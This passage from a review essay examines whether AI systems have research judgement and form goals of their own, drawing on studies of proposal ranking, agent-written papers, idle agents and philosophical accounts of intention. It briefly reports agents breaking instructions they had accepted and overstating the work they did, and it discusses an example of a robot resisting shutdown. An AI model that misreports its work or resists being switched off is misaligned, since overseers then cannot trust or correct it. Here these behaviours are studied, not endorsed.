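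The 60% also combines two kinds of pair with very different results. When models could see the research questions, Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, not far below the researchers' 76%. On the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, it was right on 31%, compared with 82% for researchers.

One reason seems to be that models favoured whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they were told not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points on average. Eighteen pairs are too few to be sure, but a system that has learned to serve whatever request it receives might well make this mistake. It would treat answering the question as the objective, when the researchers wanted to know whether the project was worth doing. If so, part of the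 apparent lack of judgement is a habit of following instructions, which developers may find easier to change than a real lack of judgement.

### Agreement with people as a yardstick

Before any discussion or filtering, two researchers who had read the same proposals agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues studied the discussions and traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work. Another 21% arose because researchers gave different weight to importance, practicality and novelty. In 17% of cases, somebody had misread the proposal.

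A simple calculation shows what the scores could mean. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability $q$. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.77$$

which gives $q \approx 0.87$. A perfect judge would then match the labels only 87% of the time, because the other labels are wrong. A model that matched 60% of the labels would be right about 64% of the time. On these assumptions, Fable 5 is much worse than the researchers at picking the better project.

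But the assumptions are doubtful. Researchers in a small field read the same papers and follow the same fashions, so they make some of the same mistakes. If they all underrate some kind of project, a model that rates those projects accurately will lose points. In some pairs, neither proposal may be better, because good researchers weigh the criteria differently. So agreement is a good measure of whether a model could replace a researcher in reviewing proposals, but somebody has to carry out the projects to find out whether the reviews are any good.

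In a more realistic test in December 2025, Baig and colleagues had an AI system write 40 proposals, picked the best two themselves, and entered them in the first selection round for a research fellowship at Anthropic. The people selecting projects didn't realize that an AI had written two of them. One came last and the other 37th out of 74. The second result suggests that a model can write a proposal that experts find respectable, but people had chosen that proposal from the 40.

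### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also compared Claude's judgement with that of its own researchers during real work, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It searched records from early 2026 for moments when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track, and found 129. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

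These figures don't show that Claude now has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's step could have been better. If two equally good researchers each chose well 80% of the time, independently of each other, the second would also choose well in 80% of the cases where the first chose badly, and would look far superior if only those cases were counted. As Anthropic acknowledges, the human choices serve as a baseline for comparing models over time. The improvement from 51% to 64% is slightly larger than chance would easily explain, though a judge from the same family of models may also be biased towards the newer model's suggestions.

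The steps were also subgoals. Someone had already decided that the crash needed explaining, and the model had to choose what to look at next.

In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) studied a bigger decision, what a project should do after its first results. They prepared 80 pairs of options from 19 machine-learning papers. A model read a project's goal and findings, then chose between a direction the project's authors had recommended and a plausible alternative from a similar paper. It saw each pair in both orders, and its answer counted as agreement only if it picked the authors' direction both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

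The eight models scored between 45% and 67.5%. They included Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which were among the best available a year ago but are well behind today's leading models. Many of the disagreements were consistent. Each model preferred the alternative in both orders for between 15% and 36% of the pairs, and usually kept that preference when the researchers reworded the prompt.

It isn't obvious that a model should agree with the authors. In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' direction was also the option more similar to the project description, so a program that always picked the more similar option would have scored 80%, higher than any model's score, without using judgement. In a small pilot, ten people chose the authors' direction in 61% of their answers. They saw each pair in only one order, so guessing would have given them 50%, and their figure can't be compared directly with the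 models'.

### Choosing among one's own experiments

In most of these studies, models chose between options that someone else had prepared, but in *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) they came up with their own. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, each read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, stated how likely each was to pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of several copies. Other AI agents then tried to carry out all 415 experiments, whatever their rank, and three AI auditors judged the results.

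The auditors and two AI judges of novelty rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. Two-thirds of all the experiments built on the paper, about a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. One paper included an argument in its appendix that a method was correct, and the four larger models, both alone and as teams, all proposed the same check of that argument first.

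The models were better at generating ideas than at choosing among them. Their first choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But Kanke found that always taking the experiment a model had written down first did almost as well (a difference of 3 percentage points, 95% interval −8 to 15), so the models' score may not reflect judgement. Models tended to write down the obvious experiment first and then rank it first. They also favoured experiments that were likely to pass, from which researchers often learn the least.

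Their forecasts had a similar weakness. Kanke scored them with the Brier score,

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability that an experiment will pass, and $o_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The models scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 they would have got by giving every experiment the average pass rate. However, a fresh copy of the same model did about as well after reading only the paper and the five descriptions. The searching and reading that went into designing an experiment gave a model no measurable advantage in predicting its result.

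These results are more informative than the study of future directions because they come from some of the strongest models available in October 2026. But there is no human baseline, and people may also favor their first idea too much. The models also had information that every experiment would run, so a careless ranking had no consequences.

### Finding directions but not approaches

Most of this evidence fits the usual view that AI systems are good at methods and weak at choosing what to work on. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite. They gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers people published in those areas in 2026. The agents came up with the problems people worked on far more often than the methods people used.

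An AI judge compared each human paper with the most similar proposals and decided whether any of them shared its problem, motivation, approach or research plan. As a reference, it also compared the human papers with each other. The table shows the share of human papers that had a match in research automation, one of the four areas, when the researchers assigned each agent a topic. The figures in brackets are relative to how often human papers matched each other.

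| Compared with the human papers | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other human papers | 19.1% | 38.3% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Proposals by Llama 4 Scout | 5.3% (28%) | 14.1% (37%) | 1.6% (35%) | 0.5% (18%) |
| Proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.4% (18%) | 4.8% (12%) | 0.4% (10%) | 0.1% (3%) |

Much of the difference between problems and approaches is unrelated to AI, because approaches are more specific than problems and human papers rarely share them either. After the table's adjustment for this, DeepSeek's proposals still do worse on approaches and plans than on problems, but Llama's do slightly better on approaches than on problems. The finding therefore holds much more clearly for DeepSeek than for Llama.

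Zhong and colleagues also counted how many of the field's directions the proposals covered, where a direction is a task together with a method. They did this only for DeepSeek and only for research automation. When they assigned topics and let agents read each other's proposals, the agents covered nearly all of the tasks and methods that people worked on, weighted by how common they were, and about half of the task-method combinations.

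But this means that people had largely assigned the directions. When the agents could choose for themselves, they produced the same number of proposals but covered only 36 different tasks, compared with 200 in the human papers. The result with assigned directions shows that models can work in a wide range of directions, but it is weak evidence that they are good at choosing them. The narrow range doesn't prove that they choose badly either, because hundreds of copies of one model with the same instructions will tend to pick the same thing, even if it is a sensible choice for each.

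None of the six models was a leading one. Llama 4 Scout dates from April 2025, and the others are mostly small, cheap models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra might do much better, but this is hard to predict because a better model didn't necessarily match more human ideas. Llama matched the most, yet human reviewers who didn't know who had written what gave its proposals an average rating of only 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek's proposals rarely matched human ideas but averaged 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers. A community's later papers record what people chose to do, and a good proposal may differ from all of them.

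Consistent with the main result, the reviewers scored AI proposals on average only 4 points below human papers for presentation but 20 points below for how likely the research was to succeed. The gap was widest for proposals that matched no human paper, so most of these were probably not brilliant ideas that everybody had missed. The comparison favours people somewhat, since failed projects seldom become papers.

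This complicates a simple division between means and ends, because an approach is a means of solving a problem, and these agents were bad at finding one. But in the tests where AI did best, models could try an approach, see a score and try again, hundreds of times if necessary, while the agents that Zhong and colleagues tested could only read papers and write. So AI's strength on given problems may depend on being able to check its work rather than on someone else having set the goal.

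### The given problems were also easy to check

The code-speed tests and the research proposals differ in two ways. In the speed tests, people supplied the goal and a clock measured the result. The proposals required a judgement about what was worth doing, and the only way to check that judgement was to ask other researchers. Either difference could explain why AI did so much better on the speed tests.

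Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, separated the two differences by giving agents problems that people had chosen but that are hard to check. The problems were the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about how a model for tabular data could detect when new data differ from the expected data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 for calls to the model, plus money for computing, to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

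The agents debugged the machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised most of the twelve collaborators who had made predictions beforehand, since nearly all of them had expected the agents to get stuck on some error. The reviewers still clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the original researchers', but gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent studying tables tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed.

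AI reviewers had pointed out many of these faults while the agents were still working. The agents' own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and they finished with more than half their budget for model calls unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

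Opus 4.8 took part in three of these studies, which allows a rough comparison that holds the model constant.

| Study | Where the problem came from | Checking the result | How Opus 4.8 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal* | People supplied it | Easy | 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts, roughly level |
| Kirgis and colleagues | People supplied it | Hard | Both papers rejected |
| Baig and colleagues | The model judged which was worth doing | Hard | 55% correct, close to guessing |

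The model did worse when checking became hard, even though people still supplied the problem. This is evidence against the idea that AI does well whenever somebody else sets the goal. But there were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had their own preferred way of answering the question.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. All three also worked on the study of the two unpublished papers, and their view explains its result well. Their view also fits some apparent exceptions. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these, an engineer gave Claude little more than access to a system in which tens of thousands of jobs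 were crashing, and Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours. The request was vague, but anyone could check the fix by seeing whether the jobs still crashed.

The most direct test so far is in *TasteVal*, which includes versions of four tasks with the scoring method hidden. Models knew that a score existed but couldn't see it, so they had to build their own measure of progress. Opus 5's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the score when they worked, so the test doesn't show whether their efficiency would have fallen as much without it.

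Hiding a score removes only the feedback a model gets while it works. But if training on problems with clear answers carries over poorly to problems without them, a model might do badly on the latter even with excellent feedback. The failed papers support this somewhat, since the agents had plenty of criticism available and made little use of it.

The two explanations also overlap. Someone who works on a question with no agreed test of success has to make a vague goal precise by deciding what would count as an answer. When the agent studying tables decided that a few failed signals were enough to settle the question, it set itself too easy a goal. So the study by Kirgis and colleagues can't show that difficulty in checking is the whole explanation. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart only when an agent chooses between projects whose results are easy to measure, and they have hardly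 tested that.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Such an experiment would independently vary who chooses the project and how easily anyone can check the result. Suppose AI agents and human researchers receive the same lists of eight possible projects. On half of the lists, every project is meant to cut the running costs of a large computer system, so a program can calculate the result as a sum of money. On the other half, every project is meant to explain something about how AI models behave, and a panel of experts judges the finished work without knowing who did it. The experimenter either assigns a project at random or lets the participant choose.

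To find out how good a choice was, the experimenter would have another team carry out all eight projects with equal budgets. If $v_i$ is the value of project $i$, $\bar{v}$ the average and $v_{\max}$ the highest, the quality of a choice is

$$q = \frac{v_{\text{chosen}} - \bar{v}}{v_{\max} - \bar{v}}$$

The score $q$ is 1 for the best project and averages 0 for random choices. With four projects worth 2, 4, 6 and 12, the average is 6, so choosing the project worth 12 gives $q = 1$ and choosing the one worth 4 gives $q = -1/3$. Using the same team for every project keeps skill at choosing separate from skill at carrying out the work.

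The two explanations predict different results:

| If AI's main weakness is | Projects that are easy to check | Projects that are hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | It does assigned projects as well as people but chooses worse | It does assigned projects as well as people but chooses worse |
| Working without a clear test of success | It matches people at both | It does worse than people at both |

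A mixed result is quite likely. AI might always be somewhat worse than people at choosing, and also do worse on whatever is hard to check. The experiment would still measure the size of each effect, which no existing study can do.

Participants should have the same chance to run a small trial before choosing from either kind of list. Otherwise a difference between the lists might arise only because one allowed more feedback. The experimenter would also need to test people in every condition, because they find unclear problems harder too. A fall in the AI's performance would be informative only if it was larger than the fall in people's performance.

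The easy-to-check half could start small. In Kanke's study, it cost about $15 to have a single agent propose five experiments and then to run them all. The other half would be far more expensive because experts may need days to review a single piece of open-ended research.

Kanke also suggests giving agents a fixed budget to divide among their own experiments, letting them change the division after the first results, and having human researchers do the same. This would test whether an agent can drop an aim as well as pick one. The agents whose papers failed gave up promising ideas too early and then pursued weak ones for days, so scoring only the first choice would miss much of what went wrong.

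## Whether AI systems form goals and intentions of their own

Even the agents that proposed their own experiments did so because somebody had asked for proposals. Researchers can learn whether AI systems form goals without such a request only by leaving them running with no task and observing what they do. Researchers also need criteria for recognizing a goal, since a system can be very active without aiming at anything in particular.

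### What an intention adds to a goal

A person can want to learn Italian without planning to do it, whereas an intention involves a commitment to act. The philosopher Bratman (1987), whose theory later shaped the design of AI agents, treats intentions as parts of larger, incomplete plans that organise what people do over time.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, give the example of a woman who decides to read a certain book today. Once she has decided, she no longer has to compare reading with everything else she could do, but she does have to choose whether to get the book from the library or the bookshop. Her decision also rules out some options. If she plans to pay for the book in cash, she can't also plan to spend all her cash at lunch, though the expensive lunch is still possible if she hasn't yet decided how to pay, because she could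 buy the book with a card.

Agents need plans because thinking takes time. An agent with unlimited computing power could work out the best action at every moment and never commit to anything, but the world may change while a real agent is thinking. Bratman and colleagues therefore designed an agent with a filter that discards options that conflict with its plans, and an override that lets important ones through. For example, a woman who has planned her day shouldn't reconsider it because a shop is having a sale, but she should if she hears that her child is ill. She gets little benefit from planning if her override is too sensitive, and carries on with a plan that no longer makes sense if it isn't sensitive enough.

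Intentions matter most when an agent's desires leave a choice open. Sartre's student could decide to stay with his mother, look for work nearby and stop thinking about boats to England, even if staying never seemed better to him than leaving. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, argues that the practical benefits of planning don't fully explain why people should stick to a plan in a particular case. He thinks keeping one's plans consistent and fairly stable is also part of governing one's own life.

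*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies this idea to AI and counts a system as more of an agent when its commitments last, guide its choices and change in response to feedback. But a language model can announce a commitment without having one. *Empty Commitments* (2026) cites studies in which agents agreed to follow instructions and then broke them, or claimed to have done more work than they had. It also examines replies that promise something the model cannot do. For example, a chatbot without a clock might offer a wake-up call. A good test for intentions therefore has to rely on what a system does.

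### Changing the facts to find out what an agent intends

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intentions for the future, such as intending to finish an article by the end of the month, from the intention *with which* someone acts, as when someone types in order to write an introduction. Bratman's theory mainly explains intentions for the future. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention with which an agent acts.

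One way to test whether someone intended an outcome is to imagine that it was going to happen anyway and see whether they would still act the same way. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money without a fire, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If something else were going to destroy Alice's car, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, although he knew the fire would do so.

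In simplified form, an agent that follows policy $\pi$ intends the outcomes $Y$ if there is some alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U \mid \pi\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[U_{Y} \mid \hat{\pi}\right]$$

where $U_Y$ is the agent's utility when $Y$ turns out exactly as it would have under $\pi$. Suppose the insurance money is worth 100 to Bob and the garage 40. Starting the fire gives him 60. If he gets the money regardless, doing nothing gives him 100, so the condition holds. If only the destruction of the car is certain, doing nothing gives him 0, and the condition fails. The full definition also requires that no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the condition. Otherwise, the car could count as intended just because it was on a list with the money.

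The definition also covers instrumental goals. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, and if it resists being switched off before the coffee is ready, it intends to stay on.

Observers usually can't see an agent's utility function or its beliefs, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which they guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They apply this to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. With the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so it hadn't been running there to get the coin. An agent that had trained with coins in many places did change course.

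The researchers also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the definition, it had intended to get the user to seek medical help. In another test, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped once the user mentioned a banana, and kept trying when the user mentioned an apple instead.

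The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence may have done more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive. It may also have revealed what the text was about, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm.

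If the other results are right, language models have had intentions of a sort for years. But GPT-4 didn't choose these goals, since the researchers supplied the one about bananas and OpenAI had trained the model to be helpful and harmless. Even a heater with a thermostat passes a crude version of the test, because it switches off if something else keeps the room warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it fits best when a system behaves like a rational agent. Passing the test is evidence that a system pursues a goal, but gives little evidence of where the goal came from.

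### The case that AI systems have no goals of their own

Jebari and Lundborg argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that a machine can't develop wide-ranging goals just by becoming more skilful. They start from Hume's view that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act. An agent can learn that it is raining by looking out of the window, but looking won't make it want rain unless it already has a related desire. New desires therefore have to come from old ones or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.

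Jebari and Lundborg call a desire *productive* to the extent that it can guide behaviour in many kinds of situation. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because it can lead to a desire for whatever food is nearby. AlphaZero's desire, in their minimal sense of the word, is to arrange pieces on a digital board into a winning position. It does not want to win chess matches, or it would try to persuade people to play. AlphaZero can derive narrower desires from the one it has, such as moving a particular pawn, but not broader ones. It would therefore never take up making paperclips, however well it played, though a paperclip maximiser could take up chess if winning led to more paperclips.

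This is convincing for AlphaZero once its training is over. But AlphaZero had no tendency to win until the training algorithm changed its parameters. Training in a more varied world could create broader desires in the same way, without any programmer writing them down. Jebari and Lundborg could answer that training is an outside influence, but that answer depends on separating the program that plays from the algorithm that updates it. Someone who counts the two as one system could say that the system developed the desire itself.

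It is also odd to attribute such narrow desires to machines at all. On that account, a thermostat wants only to switch on the air conditioning at a certain reading, not to make the room comfortable. A stone could equally have a desire to stay where it is, and would be superintelligent at satisfying it. If thermostats and stones have no desires, a machine that does have them must acquire them somehow, and training is again a likely source.

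Jebari and Lundborg discuss a machine that has a productive desire from the start, which is to turn iron ore into pig iron. As it gets smarter, it learns that there is ore under people's towns. They think nobody is likely to build such a machine by mistake. Language models make this less certain, because they learn from the writing of people with all kinds of desires, and a one-sentence prompt can give them a very broad aim.

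In *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, Drexler explains why even a very capable system might not start anything on its own. Evolution selected organisms for surviving and reproducing, so all of an animal's abilities developed to help it stay alive. AI developers select parameters for performance on tasks, not for the system's own survival, and a system may learn to do a task well without learning to want to do it. Drexler says the default result is *responsive agency*, in which a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role.

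Drexler accepts that AI systems can act on goals. A language model can imitate people who seek power or fear death, since its training data contain many examples of them. He expects these learned patterns to vary with context and to be easier to change than the drives that organise an animal's whole life. He bases this on how training works and doesn't measure how persistent the patterns are. Changes in training could also weaken the argument. If developers train agents on projects that take weeks, they will favour agents that hold on to an aim, although the aim may still come from a user.

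A lack of drives would help explain why a system doesn't look for something to do. If Drexler is right, ordinary training gives a model nothing like the need that led Schmidtz's Kate to look for a career.

### Reading goals from behaviour and from parameters

These arguments assume that people can tell whether a system has a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure this objectively.

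One approach that has been criticised attributes a goal to an agent if the goal predicts its behaviour well. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze presumably wants cheese, but it might want this particular piece, or any food, or to eat the cheese later, and all of these goals predict the same route. An experimenter can rule some of them out by changing the maze, though finer distinctions always remain. If there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing it as any other, so the mouse's behaviour can't show whether it wants cheese. Adding a second mouse makes goals even harder to infer, because a mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell.

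Researchers can also look for goals inside a system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals leave no unique mark on a network, because many different sets of parameters can perform the same task.

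This experiment is weaker than the argument about the mouse. The classifier used raw parameters, while the study that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise used activations, the temporary values a network computes as it runs. Both tasks also involved only separating two groups of points, which is hardly a goal in the sense that matters here.

Some researchers conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only describes how well a particular model fits a system, and they recommend watching how agents behave over time in realistic simulations. Some models fit much better than others, but the fit can depend on the environment. The description "it wants the coin" fit the first CoinRun agent perfectly until researchers moved the coin. An agent's goals are harder to identify when it has no assigned task, because observers have no instruction to compare its behaviour with.

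### What agents do without a task

In September 2025, Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, reported on 18 runs with six leading models of the time. The prompt told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. An agent worked in ten cycles, and its last message in one cycle became a private note to itself for the next. It could store memories and send messages to a human operator, but not run code. Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns:

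| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One of the o3 agents first read about ant colonies. Ants leave trails of chemicals called pheromones that lead others to food, and computer scientists have copied this to find short routes through networks. The agent proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to mark routes to avoid. It worked out the math for a tiny example, planned a test, wrote the program and found four mistakes by reasoning through the code without running it. As an experiment, a Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to send a message about predictability. It read its notes instead, then revised the experiment to predict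 only the type of action.

The o3 agent showed much of what Bratman expects of an intention. It chose a topic, planned the steps and kept to the project for most of the run. But nobody offered it a tempting alternative halfway through, so its commitment was never tested. No agent in the study asked for more abilities or tried to continue after its session. This fits Drexler's account, although the agents had few tools and only ten cycles.

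The consistency within models is less impressive than it looks, because Szeider ran each model only three times and used settings that make its output less random. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and design, and does not claim that the agents are conscious, even though some of them wrote at length about their feelings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them.

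A month later, *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) described an agent that used a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The agent invented its own tasks and carried them out, and it could save notes in a file for later runs. Left to itself, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs for recognising perfect numbers and squares. These are standard programming exercises, and the model had probably seen many examples in training. The agent carried out its chosen tasks very well, but sometimes forgot to record that it had finished one and chose it again in the next run. When a user asked for more original tasks, it complied once, then lost the advice because it hadn't saved it.

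Bratman's theory helps explain these failures, because a plan can't settle anything for an agent that doesn't remember making it. Nachkov and colleagues got the most varied tasks when they encouraged the agent to record each task together with what it did and the result, so the repetition doesn't show that the model couldn't think of anything else.

The largest study, *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, November 2026), put ten models into simulated public-service workplaces, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing and a city dividing up a budget. The files contained things that needed attention, including reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the records. No new events occurred, so no colleague or deadline could prompt the agent to act. Across 2,400 runs, the instructions ranged from "Do what you want" to a request for a short summary of the files.

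| | No specific task | Asked for a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Read the workplace records | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| Wrote something or set itself a task | 18.7% | 86.0% |

Most agents without a specific task just looked around until they ran out of time, and rereading files took up more than a quarter of all steps in the study. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that agents based on language models explore at random rather than out of curiosity, and that they come across useful information without learning from it. That description fits these agents well. But the models varied widely, from one that never produced anything to one that produced something in 90% of runs, though much of its output was boilerplate.

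Szeider's agents probably seem so much busier partly because their instructions said they were designed for "continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. Szeider also counted philosophical notes as a pattern of behaviour, while Kozachek and Srivastava looked for files and self-chosen tasks. Their models were mostly small or more than a year old, and today's best agents might do much more.

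### Is "do what you want" a goal?

A sceptic can say that all of these agents had a goal. A language model has learned to follow its prompt, and "do what you want" is still a request, perhaps for a convincing display of free choice. On this view, the o3 agent made a vague request precise, just as it would if asked to make a website faster. Nachkov and colleagues likewise think that no agent is completely open-ended, because its design or its prompt always limits the goals it comes up with.

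A specific instruction explains more of an AI system's choice of goal than an open-ended one does. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts work by itself when its user has been away for half an hour. It receives no task, but its developers had given it routines for inspecting and improving itself, and a policy that allowed only reversible maintenance and similar work. Those routines largely determine its goals. The instruction "Do what you want" doesn't favour ants over philosophy, so a system's choice between those subjects must come from its model, its settings or chance.

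If the wording of an instruction sets an agent's goal, changing the wording should change the agent's behavior. Kozachek and Srivastava found larger differences between models than between instructions. When they told agents to look at the files and "see what needs doing", nine of the models behaved almost as they had without that hint. But the small model in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* explored its files only if its prompt encouraged it to.

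The sceptic's point also applies to people. An employee whose manager says "work on whatever you like this month" knows the manager will look at the results, but if she spends the month on a problem she finds interesting, she has still chosen it. A better test than freedom from outside influence is whether the agent compares possibilities, settles on one for reasons that affect what it does next, and keeps to it or drops it sensibly. A model that writes a calculator because calculators are common in its training data does little of this.

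### Agents that learn to choose goals

Developers can also train agents to generate their own goals. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, list goal-setting among the abilities that their field now aims for. Researchers call agents that set their own goals *autotelic*. One way to build them is to reward progress in learning, for which a simple measure is

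$$LP(g) = p_{\text{recent}}(g) - p_{\text{earlier}}(g)$$

where $p(g)$ is how often the agent succeeds at goal $g$. Suppose a robot can already stack two blocks 95% of the time, never manages to juggle, and has improved at opening a drawer from 20% to 45%. Its progress is 0 for stacking, 0 for juggling and 0.25 for the drawer, so it practises with the drawer. Once it has mastered that, progress falls to zero and it moves on.

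Such a machine wouldn't keep counting to ten as its goal, because it would soon stop making progress. Its designers have given it something like Kate's boredom. Unlike Kate, who grows attached to what she does well, it abandons whatever it has mastered. People also chose learning progress as the standard $V$ for comparing its goals.

Other researchers let a language model judge which goals are interesting, assuming it has learned this from human writing. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions and tried to work out its recipe. Some recipes were longer than others, and some contained clues to others. The game ended with a surprise test on all the potions. The 175 human players got nothing extra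 for learning recipes, so those who learned many did so largely because they wanted to.

One measure was the entropy of a player's choices,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of rounds spent on potion $i$. It is 0 for someone who always makes the same potion and about 1.79 for someone who divides their time equally. People gradually explored and learned, each in their own way. Most of the five models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, either found one recipe and kept repeating it or did surprisingly badly. Different runs of the same model were also much alike. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as a student taking part in the study, helped only a little.

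Repeating a known recipe makes sense if each round is a task to get right, and developers train models largely on such tasks. The result therefore supports the view that models keep optimising even when nobody is scoring them. It doesn't show that they couldn't learn to choose as people do. Nachkov and colleagues point out that their model had probably never been trained to invent tasks, and they see no reason why it couldn't learn this from experience. Researchers are already working on this. In *DAEDALUS* (2026), for example, an agent builds up its memory from tasks it generates itself, although here, too, people have decided what the tasks are for.

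### Inability, lack of motivation or neither

*Read and Ignore* partly supports the idea that idle agents lack motivation rather than ability. Under the open-ended instructions, nine of the models mentioned at least one matter that needed attention in 72% of runs, but worked on one in only 4.3% of runs.

However, summarising files, which the agents did so well, is much easier than completing a hospital's pending review. An agent might leave the review alone because it couldn't do it. Researchers could test this by giving the same agent the same files under three conditions: with no task, with a request to pick the most useful piece of work and do it, and with a request to complete one particular review. An agent would be bad at choosing if it completed the review on request but picked trivial work when it had to choose. One that chose and worked well on request, but idled without a task,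 would lack only the disposition to start.

That disposition may have more to do with permission than with motivation. Agents stated that they needed an instruction in 32.4% of the open-ended runs in the simulated workplaces, compared with 1.2% in an empty test environment. The workplace records seemed to belong to somebody, and a new employee told to "do what you want" might also hesitate to change a hospital's staffing tables. If developers have trained models to wait for instructions in such settings, idling is partly a result of that training.

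Kozachek and Srivastava could test Claude Sonnet 4.5 only with the instruction to see what needed doing. It worked on one of the outstanding matters in 87% of runs, and in 35% it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. So at least one model often takes initiative, but its work isn't always reliable.

None of these studies tested how firmly an agent holds a goal it has chosen. Researchers could test this by applying Ward and colleagues' method to a self-chosen project. For example, when the o3 agent started designing its ant-inspired algorithm, the operator could have given it a finished, tested version. The agent would stop designing and start using the algorithm if it wanted the algorithm itself, but would probably begin a similar project if it only wanted to look busy. The operator could also offer it an unrelated puzzle halfway through the project, and later show it a proof that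 the algorithm couldn't work. An agent with an intention in Bratman's sense would ignore the puzzle and give up the project after reading the proof.

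## What the gap would mean for the limits and risks of goal-directed AI

Suppose AI systems stay roughly as they are now, very good at work that people set but unreliable at deciding what the work should be. People would still choose the research directions, and research could move only as fast as they made those choices. How much this would slow research depends on how much of the work consists of choosing directions.

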